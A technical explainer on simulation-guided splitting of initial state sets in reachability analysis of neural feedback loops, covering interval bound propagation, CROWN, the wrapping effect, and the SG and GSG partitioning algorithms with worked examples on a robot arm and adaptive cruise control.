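# Simulation-guided splitting of initial state sets in the reachability analysis of neural feedback loops

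## Bounding the states a neural feedback loop can reach, and why splitting the initial set helps

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network computes the control input from the system's state, or from measurements of that state. For example, a drone's sensors measure its position and velocity, and a trained network turns the measurements into a thrust command. The drone moves, and the cycle repeats. Reachability analysis studies where such a system can end up when engineers know its starting state only to within some range. Simulation-guided splitting methods make this analysis more precise. They cut the set of possible starting states into pieces, compute a guaranteed bound on the states reachable from each piece, and use simulated trajectories to decide which piece to cut next.

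Most of this work treats time as a series of discrete steps. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + c + ωₜ

where x is the state (a list of n numbers), A and B are known matrices, c is a known input, ω is a disturbance of limited size and u is the network's output. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the system can occupy at that time when started anywhere in the initial set. It obeys a simple recursion: apply the network and the dynamics to every state in one step's reachable set, and the result is the next step's.

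Computing this set exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so verifiers compute a sound bound, or over-approximation, which is a set, usually a box, that contains the whole reachable set. Such bounds can prove that the system finishes inside a goal region and avoids a danger region on the way. If the bound for the last step lies inside the goal, every trajectory ends there. If none of the bounds overlaps the danger region, no trajectory enters it. (*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a slightly looser definition of reaching the goal, in which different trajectories may enter it at different steps.) When a bound does overlap the danger region, the analysis is inconclusive, because the controller may be unsafe or the bound may just be too big. Simulation can reveal a dangerous trajectory, but it cannot prove that the system is safe, because a trajectory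 that wasn't simulated may still enter the danger region.

A verifier's usefulness therefore depends on how tight its bounds are and how much computation they require. This tradeoff is still unresolved, and as of September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle."

### Pushing a box through a network

Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, use "propagator" for an algorithm that takes a set of inputs or initial states and returns a sound bound on the resulting outputs or states. Two propagators are common in this literature, and both give looser bounds as the input set grows.

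Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a box through the network one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) describes the box by its midpoint μ and its half-width r in each coordinate. An affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each entry of W. If an activation function never decreases, applying it to both ends of each interval gives the new interval. This holds for the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

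The looseness comes from |W|. For example, a network that adds two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), computes the absolute value of x, so inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs between 0 and 1. IBP puts each neuron between 0 and 1 and adds the ranges, which gives 0 to 2. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. This is the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats two appearances of the same variable as if they could vary independently. The way a formula is written can also affect the bound. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) illustrates this with a function that includes the term (x₁ + x₂)², where both variables run from −1 to 1. The interval bound on this term is 0 to 4, which is exact, but expanding the term to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² loosens the bound to −2 to 4.

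Interval bounds are especially loose for neural networks because each layer starts from the overestimated box of the layer before, as *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out. But the overestimate scales with the size of the input box. For inputs between −r and r, IBP bounds the output of the absolute-value network between 0 and 2r, while the true range is 0 to r, so halving the width of the box halves the overestimate.

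Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. It works in these steps:

- Find the range [l, u] of values that can enter each neuron, by bounding the earlier layers first.
- Replace each neuron by two straight lines. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is itself a straight line over that range and nothing is lost. If the range straddles zero (an "unstable" neuron), the upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, with slope 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and slope 0 otherwise, whichever leaves less area between line and ReLU.
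- Work backwards from the output. For an upper bound, substitute a neuron's upper line where its weight is positive and its lower line where its weight is negative, and repeat layer by layer until only the input x is left.
- Maximise or minimise the resulting linear function over the input box, which has a closed-form answer.

For the absolute-value network on [−1, 1], the two chords are 0.5(x + 1) and 0.5(−x + 1). Their slopes cancel and they add up to 1, so CROWN returns the true range, [0, 1].

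All of CROWN's slack arises at the unstable neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the relaxation error of such a neuron as the area between its bounding lines and the true ReLU. At an input of zero, the chord is u|l|/(u + |l|) above the ReLU, which is r/2 when the range is −r to r. A larger input set makes more neurons unstable and widens the ranges of those that already are. Zhang and colleagues observe that the slopes and intercepts of the final linear bounds also change with the size of the input set, because they depend on every intermediate l and u.

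CROWN can give much tighter bounds than IBP. Everett, Habibi and How measured how much the area of each propagator's bounding box exceeded that of the true one without any splitting. Over ten random networks with two inputs, 100 hidden neurons and two outputs, the excess averaged 78 times the true area for IBP and 3.3 times for CROWN. On deeper networks the figures were about 8 billion and 240,000, so even CROWN's bounds were too loose to be useful there without splitting.

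### What the loop adds

In a feedback loop, the current state affects the next state both directly through the dynamics and indirectly through the network, and an analysis that ignores this can give loose bounds. For example, let the system be x′ = x + u, where x′ is the next state, let the controller be u = −0.5x, and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. Then x′ = 0.5x, and the true reachable set after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that bounds x and u separately has x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times too wide. This bound is even wider than the initial set, so the state appears as if it might be growing when it actually halves at every step. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes the same failure in a compositional analysis of a stable closed loop.

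A tighter propagator does not fix this by itself. Two ReLU neurons can implement the controller as u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], CROWN then bounds u between −0.75x − 0.25 and −0.75x + 0.25. The resulting range for u is [−1, 1], which is looser than IBP's [−0.5, 0.5]. But if the verifier adds x to both lines before taking the range, x′ lies between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, which gives the exact bound [−0.5, 0.5]. CROWN is useful in a loop because it relates the control to the state, and a verifier that keeps only the range of u loses that relation.

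Everett and colleagues measured the same effect in 2021 on a double integrator, a two-state model of a mass that a force pushes along a line. They used the same network for both of their tests, with two hidden layers of five neurons each. When they bounded the controls with CROWN and treated them as independent of the state, they got a box whose extra area was 654,556 times the true area. Their own method, Reach-LP, feeds CROWN's linear functions into the dynamics. It reduced the extra area to 1,590 times the true area and took slightly less computing time. That excess is still far too large to be of much use because of what happens over several steps.

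Each step's bound is the starting set for the next step, so the overestimate compounds. In the one-dimensional loop with separate bounds, the bound's half-width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step while the true half-width halves. After five steps the bound is ±7.59 and the true range is ±0.031, a ratio of 243.

With two or more state variables, the shape of the bound also adds slack. When a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times longer than the square's. If that box is then rotated by 45 degrees and boxed again, and the process is repeated, after eight turns the real square is back where it began but the bound is 16 times too long on each side. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, in *On Taylor Model Based Integration of ODEs*, list it and the dependency problem as separate sources of overestimation in interval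 methods. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, shows it in a digital filter with two state variables and no neural network. The filter's true values settle down because the largest eigenvalue of its matrix A has magnitude 0.95. But the widths of the interval bounds depend on |A|, the matrix without its minus signs, whose largest eigenvalue is about 2.2, and the width grew from 0.1 at step 1 to 117 at step 10. IBP is loose inside a network because it loses signs in the same way.

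In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) use "wrapping effect" more broadly, to mean all the interval error that accumulates around a loop. They proved a limit on how wide the bound from their own interval method can get. This limit grows exponentially in time and depends on how fast the closed loop can expand within the cell, the cell's initial width, and how loosely the verifier bounds the network.

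### Splitting the initial set

Of the things in that list, a verifier can freely change only the width of the initial cell. It can cut the initial set into cells, run the propagator on each, and take the union of the results. The union is still a sound bound because every starting state lies in some cell.

For the one-dimensional loop, we can calculate how much splitting tightens the bound when x and u are still bounded separately. If we divide [−1, 1] into k equal cells, a cell with midpoint m has half-width 1/k, and its bound has midpoint 0.5m and half-width 1.5/k. The rightmost cell has midpoint 1 − 1/k, so its bound reaches up to 0.5(1 − 1/k) + 1.5/k = 0.5 + 1/k. By symmetry, the whole bound is ±(0.5 + 1/k), so doubling the number of cells halves the excess width. If the specification requires the state to land within ±0.6, one cell is too few to prove it, but ten are enough.

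Over several steps the same halving holds, from a much worse start. After five steps the bound is about ±(0.031 + 7.56/k).

| Cells | Bound after one step | Bound after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.5 | ±7.59 |
| 4 | ±0.75 | ±1.92 |
| 16 | ±0.563 | ±0.504 |
| 64 | ±0.516 | ±0.149 |
| 256 | ±0.504 | ±0.061 |
| True set | ±0.5 | ±0.031 |

Even 256 cells leave the five-step bound about twice as wide as the truth, and this is a system with one state variable.

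Splitting the input set tightens the bounds for interval methods on neural networks in general. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) derives this from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, so the overestimate shrinks along with the input interval. According to the same paper, bisecting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as the number of input dimensions rises. A uniform grid that cuts each axis into r intervals has rⁿ cells in n dimensions, and each cell requires one run of the propagator.

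Splitting each axis into four intervals produces a manageable 16 cells for two state variables, but 4,096 for the six-variable quadrotor model that Everett and colleagues analysed in 2021. They bounded a two-second flight in 0.11 seconds with one cell and 1.74 seconds with 16. At that rate, the full grid would take more than seven minutes. They also analysed a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station, which took about 25 seconds per run. Halving every axis of that initial set would produce 2²⁷⁰ cells, or about 2 × 10⁸¹.

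Most of those cells would be unnecessary anyway. In the one-dimensional loop, a cell from a to b, somewhere between 0 and 1, has an upper bound of b − a/2. For the cell from 0 to 0.5 that is 0.5, the edge of the true set, so cutting the cell further cannot improve the overall result. Only the two end cells have bounds that extend beyond the true set. Suppose a verifier bounds the whole set, bisects it, and from then on bisects only the two end cells. Each round takes four runs, and the bounds of the cells it leaves behind reach exactly to the true edge. After five such rounds the bound is ±(0.5 + 1/64), which takes 23 runs in total. A uniform grid needs 64 runs for the same bound. To reach ±(0.5 + 1/1024), the selective scheme needs 39 runs and the grid 1,024.

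This calculation picks the end cells by comparing them with the true reachable set, which is unknown in a real problem. Simulation-guided methods use an estimate from sampled trajectories instead.

### Sampled hull, excess, error and calls

The sampled hull is an estimate of the reachable set. It is the smallest box around the states reached by simulating forward from randomly chosen states in the initial set (some experiments use the convex hull instead). Because the system can really reach every simulated state, the sampled hull never extends past the hull of the true reachable set, and it usually falls a little short.

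The excess of a cell is how far its bound extends beyond the sampled hull. Suppose the outermost samples in the one-dimensional loop start at −0.96 and 0.92 and land at −0.48 and 0.46, which are the ends of the hull. With four equal cells, the bound for the cell from 0.5 to 1 reaches 0.75, an excess of 0.29. The cell at the other end has an excess of 0.27, and the two inner cells have 0.04 and 0.02. The partitioner is the algorithm that selects which cell to split next and where. A partitioner that splits the cell with the largest excess would start with the cell from 0.5 to 1. Simulation-guided partitioners stop refining a cell once its bound lies inside the hull.

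Experimenters compare finished results by their error, which is the area or volume of the bound divided by that of a reference set, minus one. The reference set comes from much heavier sampling, so it too can be slightly small. The figures of 78, 3.3 and 1,590 above are errors of this kind. In the one-dimensional loop, the error with k cells is 2/k after one step. Because the error compares areas or volumes, a large error can correspond to a much smaller excess in side length. An error of 1,590 in two dimensions means a box about 40 times too long on each side. In 2020, Everett and colleagues reported an average IBP error of 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for networks with ten outputs, which corresponds to sides roughly 50 times too long. Errors from problems of different dimension are therefore not directly comparable.

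The unit of computation is the propagator call, one run of the propagator on one cell. Running time closely follows the number of calls. On the double integrator, Reach-LP took 0.017 seconds for one cell and 0.265 seconds for 16. Call counts don't depend on hardware, but they also don't show how much computation each call takes. An IBP call takes about as much computation as two passes through the network, while the computation for a CROWN call grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Call counts are therefore a fair way to compare two partitioners that share a propagator, but comparing different propagators requires running times.

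## The two-joint robot arm: the first simulation-guided splitting algorithm

Simulation-guided splitting began with a two-joint robot arm without a feedback loop. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) trained a small network to predict the position (x, y) of the arm's end from its two joint angles. The network has five hidden neurons with tanh activations, an S-shaped function that never decreases. All the training data came from a "normal working zone" in which both angles lie between 75 and 105 degrees. Because the arm occasionally leaves this zone, they wanted a guarantee that the predicted x stays between −14 and 3, and the predicted y between 1 and 17, whenever both angles are between 60 and 120 degrees.

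Xiang and colleagues first used a uniform grid. They ran the network once at the centre of each cell and added a guaranteed limit on how far the output could move within that cell. With cells 0.1 radians wide, the result was inconclusive. They then ran 5,000 random simulations, and none left the safe region, but that did not prove the network safe. A grid with cells 0.04 radians wide did prove it, but needed 729 cells (27 by 27). It used these small cells everywhere, even where much larger ones would have been enough.

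In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) replaced the grid with an algorithm that uses simulations to find where small cells are useful. Later papers call it SG, for "simulation-guided".

### How SG works

SG takes a network, a box of inputs, a number of simulations N and a tolerance ε, which sets how small the cells may get. Its propagator is IBP. It works in these steps:

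- Run the network on N inputs, either random or evenly spaced, and find the sampled hull of the N outputs.
- Bound the whole input set with one propagator call, and put the set and its bound on a list.
- Take a cell off the list. If its bound lies inside the sampled hull, store the bound and leave the cell alone from then on.
- If the bound sticks out and the cell's longest side is greater than ε, cut the cell in half, bound both halves and put them on the list.
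- If the bound sticks out but the cell has already reached the tolerance, store the bound as it is.
- When the list is empty, return the union of the stored bounds.

Any sound box around the outputs has to contain the sampled hull, so a cell whose bound lies inside the hull can't make the final box too big. SG treats all the other cells alike, however far their bounds extend beyond the hull. A greedy variant from later in 2020 starts with the worst cell.

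Xiang and colleagues based SG on the Moore-Skelboe algorithm, which computes the range of a function over a box. Madsen and Skelboe, in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization*, trace its origins to Ramon Moore's work in the 1960s. Moore showed that cutting each of n input intervals into N parts and combining the interval bounds shrinks the error in proportion to 1/N. But this takes Nⁿ evaluations, so halving the error multiplies the number of evaluations by 2ⁿ. In 1974 Skelboe proposed refining only the cells that determine the two ends of the range. If the function reaches its extremes at a finite number of isolated points, each halving of the error adds a roughly constant number of evaluations. That number still contains a factor of 2ⁿ, so problems with many inputs still take a lot of computation.

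To find a minimum, the Moore-Skelboe algorithm keeps a list of boxes that together cover the input set, and always splits the one with the lowest lower bound. It needs no samples to choose this box. Finding the maximum takes a second search, so a network with m outputs needs 2m searches, which SG replaces with a single test against its sampled hull. Van Emden and Moa's *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic* contains a precedent for this test. It suggests evaluating the function at points inside the boxes. The minimum can't be higher than any of these values, so the algorithm can delete every box whose lower bound is above one of them. SG's test applies the same reasoning to the minimum and maximum of every output.

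### Why the samples cannot make the bound wrong

Simulations can miss the most extreme outputs, but they only affect which cells SG splits, and the result is sound whichever cells those are.

Let x be any input in the input set. At the start, x lies in the only cell on the list. When SG splits a cell containing x, at least one half contains x and goes on the list with its own bound. When SG stops refining a cell, it stores the cell's bound. So once the list is empty, at least one stored bound belongs to a cell containing x. The propagator is sound, so this bound contains the network's output for x. This holds for every x, so the union of the stored bounds contains every possible output, regardless of the sampled hull.

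A bad hull therefore affects only SG's running time or the tightness of its bounds. With a single simulation, the hull is one point, so almost no bound fits inside it and SG splits nearly everything down to the tolerance. If a programming error made the hull much too large, the first bound would pass the test, and SG would return this loose but still sound bound without splitting anything.

A stronger result holds for IBP. Xiang and colleagues prove that IBP is "inclusion monotonic", which means that the bound for a smaller cell always lies inside the bound for any larger cell that contains it. With IBP, SG therefore returns the same bounding box as a uniform grid with SG's smallest cell size. Where SG kept a larger cell, the grid's smaller cells have bounds inside the sampled hull, which any sound box must contain. Everywhere else, SG and the grid use the same cells. So as long as the samples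 come from correct simulations, they affect only how many calls it takes to compute the final box, not the box itself.

CROWN lacks this property. For example, suppose a network outputs ReLU(x). If x runs from −1.1 to 1, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 and returns a lower bound of 0. If x runs from −0.9 to 1, it uses slope 1 and returns −0.9, which is looser even though the cell is smaller. SG with CROWN is still sound, but its box can differ from the grid's.

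Xiang and colleagues also prove that, for a cell of width w, IBP's bound is at most γw wide, where γ = ξᴸ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖W_L‖. L is the number of layers, ξ limits the slope of the activation functions, and ‖W‖ is the norm of a layer's weight matrix, which measures how much the layer can stretch its input. Each bound also contains at least one real output, so SG's final box extends past the true one by at most γε on any side. In a deep network, γ can be so large that this guarantee has little practical value, but it explains why the tolerance can apply to the width of the input cells when the goal is a tight bound on the outputs.

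### A problem in the published pseudocode

The published pseudocode differs from the steps above when a cell has reached the tolerance and still sticks out. It executes a "Break", which ends the entire loop, instead of storing the bound and moving on. It then returns the union of the stored bounds and the bounds still on the list. If a programmer follows this literally, the cells left on the list may be much wider than ε, and the result may be much looser than one would expect from the tolerance. The union also omits the bound of the cell that triggered the stop, because the loop took that cell off the list before testing it.

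The missing cell can make the result unsound. Take the one-dimensional loop x′ = x − 0.5x, with x starting between −1 and 1, and suppose the propagator returns the exact range for every cell. Suppose also that the simulations land between −0.48 and 0.46 and the tolerance is 0.25. If the algorithm always takes the newest cell and adds right halves last, it reaches the cell from 0.75 to 1. The bound for that cell is 0.375 to 0.5, which extends beyond the simulated range, so the splitting loop ends. The bounds on the list cover −0.5 to 0.375, but a trajectory that starts at 1 lands at 0.5.

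Everett and colleagues describe SG consistently with this literal reading: it takes the newest cell first and terminates when a cell reaches the threshold. They also add the sampled hull to the result, which would extend the bound in this example to 0.46, still short of 0.5.

The text of Xiang and colleagues' paper supports the version that continues, since it describes bisection "until the width of subdivisions becomes less than the predefined tolerance". The order in which the algorithm processes cells also matters here, but the pseudocode doesn't specify it. If the algorithm always takes the oldest cell first and the input set is a square, it has processed every wider cell by the time it reaches the first small one. Stopping early then doesn't reduce tightness, although it still loses a cell.

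The "Break" may be left over from an earlier algorithm. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) uses almost the same loop to check whether any output can reach an unsafe region. Its algorithm splits a cell when the cell's bound overlaps the unsafe region. If the bound still overlaps when the cell is at the tolerance, the algorithm stops and returns "Uncertain". Stopping is correct there because one unresolved cell prevents a proof of safety. An algorithm that bounds all the outputs, however, has to account for every cell.

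### SG on the one-dimensional loop

In the one-dimensional loop, a verifier that bounds x and u separately can match the result of 1,024 uniform cells with 39 propagator calls if it knows the true reachable set and splits only the two end cells. SG's rule makes the same splits without that knowledge, provided that the simulations include both ends of the initial set, so that the sampled hull is exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

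The first bound, [−1.5, 1.5], extends past the hull on both sides, so SG cuts the initial set at 0. The bounds of both halves also extend past the hull, so SG cuts each half again. In these cuts and every later one, the inner half's bound just fits inside the hull, so SG continues to cut only the outer half.

If the outermost cells have width h, the bound on x′ is ±(0.5 + h/2).

| Width of the outermost cells | Bound on x′ | SG cells | SG propagator calls | Uniform cells for the same bound |
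|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no split) | ±1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ±1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | ±0.75 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 1/4 | ±0.625 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 1/32 | ±0.516 | 12 | 23 | 64 |
| 1/512 | ±0.501 | 20 | 39 | 1,024 |

Every split replaces one cell with two and takes two calls, so a run that ends with k cells takes 2k − 1 calls. This overhead makes SG slightly worse than a grid in the first few rows. With a tolerance of 1/512, SG ends with 20 cells after 39 calls. Skelboe's original version, which searches for the minimum and the maximum separately, would take 42 calls, because it would compute the first three bounds twice.

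This example is close to the best case for SG, because the hull is exact and each end of the reachable set comes from a single starting state. With two state variables, a whole edge of the initial set can lead to the same extreme value. SG then has to refine all the cells along that edge, and their number doubles each time their width halves.

### The arm: 397 intervals instead of 16,384

For the robot arm, Xiang and colleagues ran SG with 1,000 simulations and a tolerance of 0.01 radians, and compared it with a uniform grid at the same tolerance. The input set is a square with sides of about 1.047 radians. Each side must be halved seven times to get below 0.01 radians, so the grid has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.

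Both methods put x between −12.0258 and 1.1173 and y between 2.8432 and 14.8902, well inside the safe region. SG used 397 intervals, 2.4% as many as the grid, and took 0.142 seconds. The grid took 4.43 seconds, about 31 times as long.

The two ranges agree to all four decimal places, as they should if SG refined every cell that stuck out. This suggests that the experiment didn't follow the pseudocode in taking the newest cell first and stopping early, which would probably have left some large cells and a looser range.

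If the 397 intervals are only the final cells, SG made 793 propagator calls, about a twenty-first of the grid's 16,384. If they include every cell that SG bounded along the way, it made 397, about a forty-first. Counting each IBP call as two network runs, the 1,000 simulations add the equivalent of about 500 calls. For a network this small, the guidance therefore takes about as much arithmetic as the splitting.

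Proving that the arm is safe requires even less splitting. The 2018 algorithm of Xiang and colleagues proved the same safety property with only 15 intervals. The arm's true range is almost 2 away from the nearest limit, so large cells are good enough almost everywhere, and the algorithm does not split them further to tighten the bounds. On a harder problem, a random network with five hidden layers, it needed 4,095 intervals, compared with 111,556 for the uniform grid.

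So if the only goal is to check whether the outputs stay within known limits, using those limits to guide the splitting is more efficient. SG is useful when there are no such limits and a later calculation requires a tight output range. This is the case in a feedback loop, where the network's output is a control signal and the safety requirement applies to the state.

### Adding the physical system

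Xiang and colleagues combined SG with a reachability tool for differential equations, which describe how the controlled system moves in continuous time. Their controller takes a measurement at regular intervals and holds its output constant until the next one. For each interval, the method works as follows:

- From the current bound on the state, compute the range of possible measurements, and add the range of any outside inputs, such as a speed set by the driver.
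- Run SG on this box to bound the control signal.
- Give the reachability tool the bounds on the state and the control. It returns a bound on the state throughout the interval and at its end.
- Start the next interval from the bound at the end of this one.

For the third step, they used CORA, a toolbox for the reachability analysis of continuous systems. Their MATLAB tool, *IGNNV*, implements both simulation-guided and specification-guided splitting.

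They tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to follow another. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controller is a tanh network with two layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.2 seconds it receives the driver's set speed, the desired time gap, the following car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and it returns an acceleration command.

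In the test, the front car brakes with an acceleration command of −2. The front car starts between 94 and 96 metres along the road, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres. Both initially travel at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The distance between them must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 100,000 simulations, the bound on the distance stayed above this threshold for the full five seconds, which proves that the system is safe in this scenario.

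The scenario isn't very demanding, though. The cars start at least 83 metres apart, and the threshold at 30.2 metres per second is 52.3 metres. According to the paper's equations, if the following car held its speed, it would still be more than 56 metres behind after five seconds. The controller can therefore pass without braking, as long as it doesn't speed the car up much. Xiang and colleagues gave no running time or number of cells for this test, and no result without splitting, so we can't tell from it how much the simulations helped.

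The simulations may not have helped at all in the first interval. The network's inputs start with widths of 0.2 for the car's speed, 3 for the distance and 0.4 for the relative speed. If the set speed is a single value, eight halvings in total bring these widths down to the tolerance, which gives 256 cells. Splitting everything would take at most 511 IBP calls, or about as much arithmetic as 1,000 runs of the network, while the simulations took 100,000 runs. In later intervals the bound on the state may be wider, so the simulations could make more cells unnecessary.

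A more fundamental limitation is that the samples guide only the bound on the network's output. SG gives the reachability tool a range for the control signal, and the tool combines that range with the whole set of states. Bounding x and u separately in this way discards the information about which states lead to which controls.

In the one-dimensional loop with the two-ReLU controller, IBP returns the exact range of u on the first call. If the simulations include both ends of the initial set, the bound fits inside the sampled hull and SG stops without splitting. The verifier then adds the ranges of x and u and gets ±1.5, the same bound as without SG. More simulations or a smaller tolerance would make no difference, because the bound on the network is already exact.

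The 20-cell result for the same loop depends on applying SG's rule to the next state, x′, instead of to u. The simulations then have to run through the dynamics as well as the network. Everett and colleagues made this change in 2021 after finding SG's bounds loose on the double integrator.

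## Random networks and the same arm: greedy choice of the next cell

Later in 2020, Everett and colleagues replaced IBP in SG with tighter propagators such as CROWN and changed the order in which the algorithm splits cells. SG takes cells off its list in a fixed order, while their greedy simulation-guided partitioner (GSG) always splits the cell with the largest excess. They tested both changes on random networks and on the robot arm. The tighter propagator gave large improvements. The greedy order also usually helped, but it made the bounds looser on one group of networks.

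### Separating the propagator from the partitioner

Until then, researchers had developed propagators and partitioners separately. Work on propagators mostly pushed the whole input set through the network at once, while SG split the input set carefully but used only IBP. Everett and colleagues combined the two in a framework with three nested parts:

- The analyzer sets the goal. It specifies the shape of the output bound, such as a box or a convex hull, and when to stop, such as after two seconds or 100 propagator calls. It also selects the other two parts.
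- The partitioner decides which cell to split next.
- The propagator bounds the outputs of each cell that the partitioner gives it.

The partitioner uses only the propagator's bound, so any partitioner works with any propagator. Everett and colleagues ran SG and GSG with IBP, CROWN and a slower propagator based on semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation. Every combination is sound as long as the propagator is, because the samples only affect which cells the partitioner splits. *nfl_veripy*, a later software package for verifying neural feedback loops, keeps the propagator as a replaceable part.

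### Splitting the worst cell first

GSG starts like SG, with simulations and one analyzer call on the whole input set. It then repeatedly finds the cell whose bound extends furthest beyond the sampled hull, cuts it in half and bounds both halves. When the analyzer's budget runs out, GSG merges the bounds of all the current cells.

According to *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), SG may choose a cell that doesn't currently affect the overall bound, while GSG always chooses one that pushes the bound outwards. Splitting the cell GSG chooses doesn't always help much, because the overall bound shrinks only as far as the next-worst cell on the same side.

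The order in which the algorithms split cells matters only if the budget runs out before they finish. If both use the same hull and tolerance and continue until no cell above the tolerance sticks out of the hull, they split exactly the same cells.

Suppose that, for the one-dimensional loop x′ = x − 0.5x, the simulations include both ends of the initial set, the tolerance is 1/512, and SG takes the newest cell first and adds the right half of each split cell last. SG then refines the right end down to the tolerance before it starts on the left end, while GSG alternates between the two ends.

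| Propagator calls | SG, newest cell first | GSG |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1 to 0.531 | −0.625 to 0.625 |
| 21 | −1 to 0.501 | −0.531 to 0.516 |
| 39 | −0.501 to 0.501 | −0.501 to 0.501 |

After 21 calls, SG's bound is 1.50 wide and GSG's is 1.05 wide, while the true set has width 1. After 39 calls, the two bounds are identical. Taking the oldest cell first would also fix the problem here, because SG would then alternate between the ends as GSG does.

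### Measuring excess for different shapes

SG always compares cells with a box around the samples. GSG measures the excess according to the shape that the analyzer wants:

- For lower bounds, it is how far the cell's bound extends below the lowest sample.
- For a box, it is how far the cell's bound extends beyond the sampled box on any side.
- For a convex hull, it is how far the cell's bound extends beyond the convex hull of the samples.

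These can lead to different choices. For example, suppose a network has two outputs and the samples fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sampled box is then the unit square. Three cells have these bounds:

| Cell | Bound on first output | Bound on second output | Excess for lower bounds | Excess for a box | Excess for a convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
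| B | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

GSG would split B for lower bounds, C for a box and A for a convex hull. SG would not split A for any of these, because A's bound lies inside the sampled box.

Everett and colleagues also calculated how much splitting reduces the area of the output bounds in a simple case, a single linear layer with two outputs and IBP as the propagator. Suppose the two outputs change by v₁ and v₂ as one input runs across its range. Cutting that range at a fraction r reduces the area of the combined bounds by 2r(1 − r)|v₁||v₂|. This reduction is largest when r is one half, which supports cutting cells in the middle. If the partitioner keeps halving cells along the same input, the total reduction approaches |v₁||v₂|.

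For example, let the outputs be x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The true output set is a diamond of area 2, and IBP returns a box of area 4 around it. Cutting x₁ in half gives two overlapping boxes that together cover an area of 3.5, and further cuts along x₁ bring the total down towards 3.

However, the smallest box around all of these pieces still has area 4. When the goal is a box, splitting doesn't help with a single linear layer, because IBP's box is already exact there. The benefit then has to come from stacking several layers and from the activations between them, which the calculation leaves out.

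### Growing one large cell at the start

Both SG and GSG use calls on the middle of the input set, where the outputs are often far from the edge of the reachable set. The adaptive variant of GSG, called AGSG, tries to remove this region with one large cell. It works in these steps:

- Start from the input whose output is in the middle of the simulated outputs.
- Grow a box around this input in steps of a fixed size, as long as the propagator's bound on the box stays inside the sampled hull.
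- Cut the rest of the input set into rectangles and use them as GSG's starting cells.

Everett and colleagues describe the last step only for two inputs, where the rest of the input set forms at most four rectangles, and leave higher dimensions to future work. The geometry extends easily, since 2n boxes are enough to cover what remains of an n-dimensional box after a smaller box inside it is removed. But the benefit may shrink as the dimension grows, because a central box that spans 80% of each axis fills 64% of a two-dimensional input set and only 26% of a six-dimensional one.

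Growing the box also takes propagator calls. In the one-dimensional loop, AGSG would start at 0 and, with steps of 0.1, use four calls to find that ±0.1, ±0.2 and ±0.3 are small enough and ±0.4 is too big. Bounding the two remaining pieces would take two more calls and give an overall bound of ±0.85. GSG reaches ±0.75 with seven calls. The large cell therefore has no clear advantage here, where bisection already sets aside the middle of the set quickly.

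### Two-second runs on a random network and the arm

Everett and colleagues first compared the algorithms on one random ReLU network with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. Both inputs ranged from 0 to 1. Each algorithm had two seconds to bound the convex hull of the outputs.

With CROWN, GSG used 280 cells and AGSG used 275. Both had an error of 0.018, meaning the area of the bound was 1.8% too large. This was more than 79% lower than the error of SG with CROWN and 95% lower than that of SG with IBP, which implies errors of about 0.09 and 0.36 for those two. Switching from IBP to CROWN therefore reduced SG's error about fourfold, and switching from SG to GSG reduced it about fivefold again. AGSG's large first cell saved five cells but didn't reduce the error.

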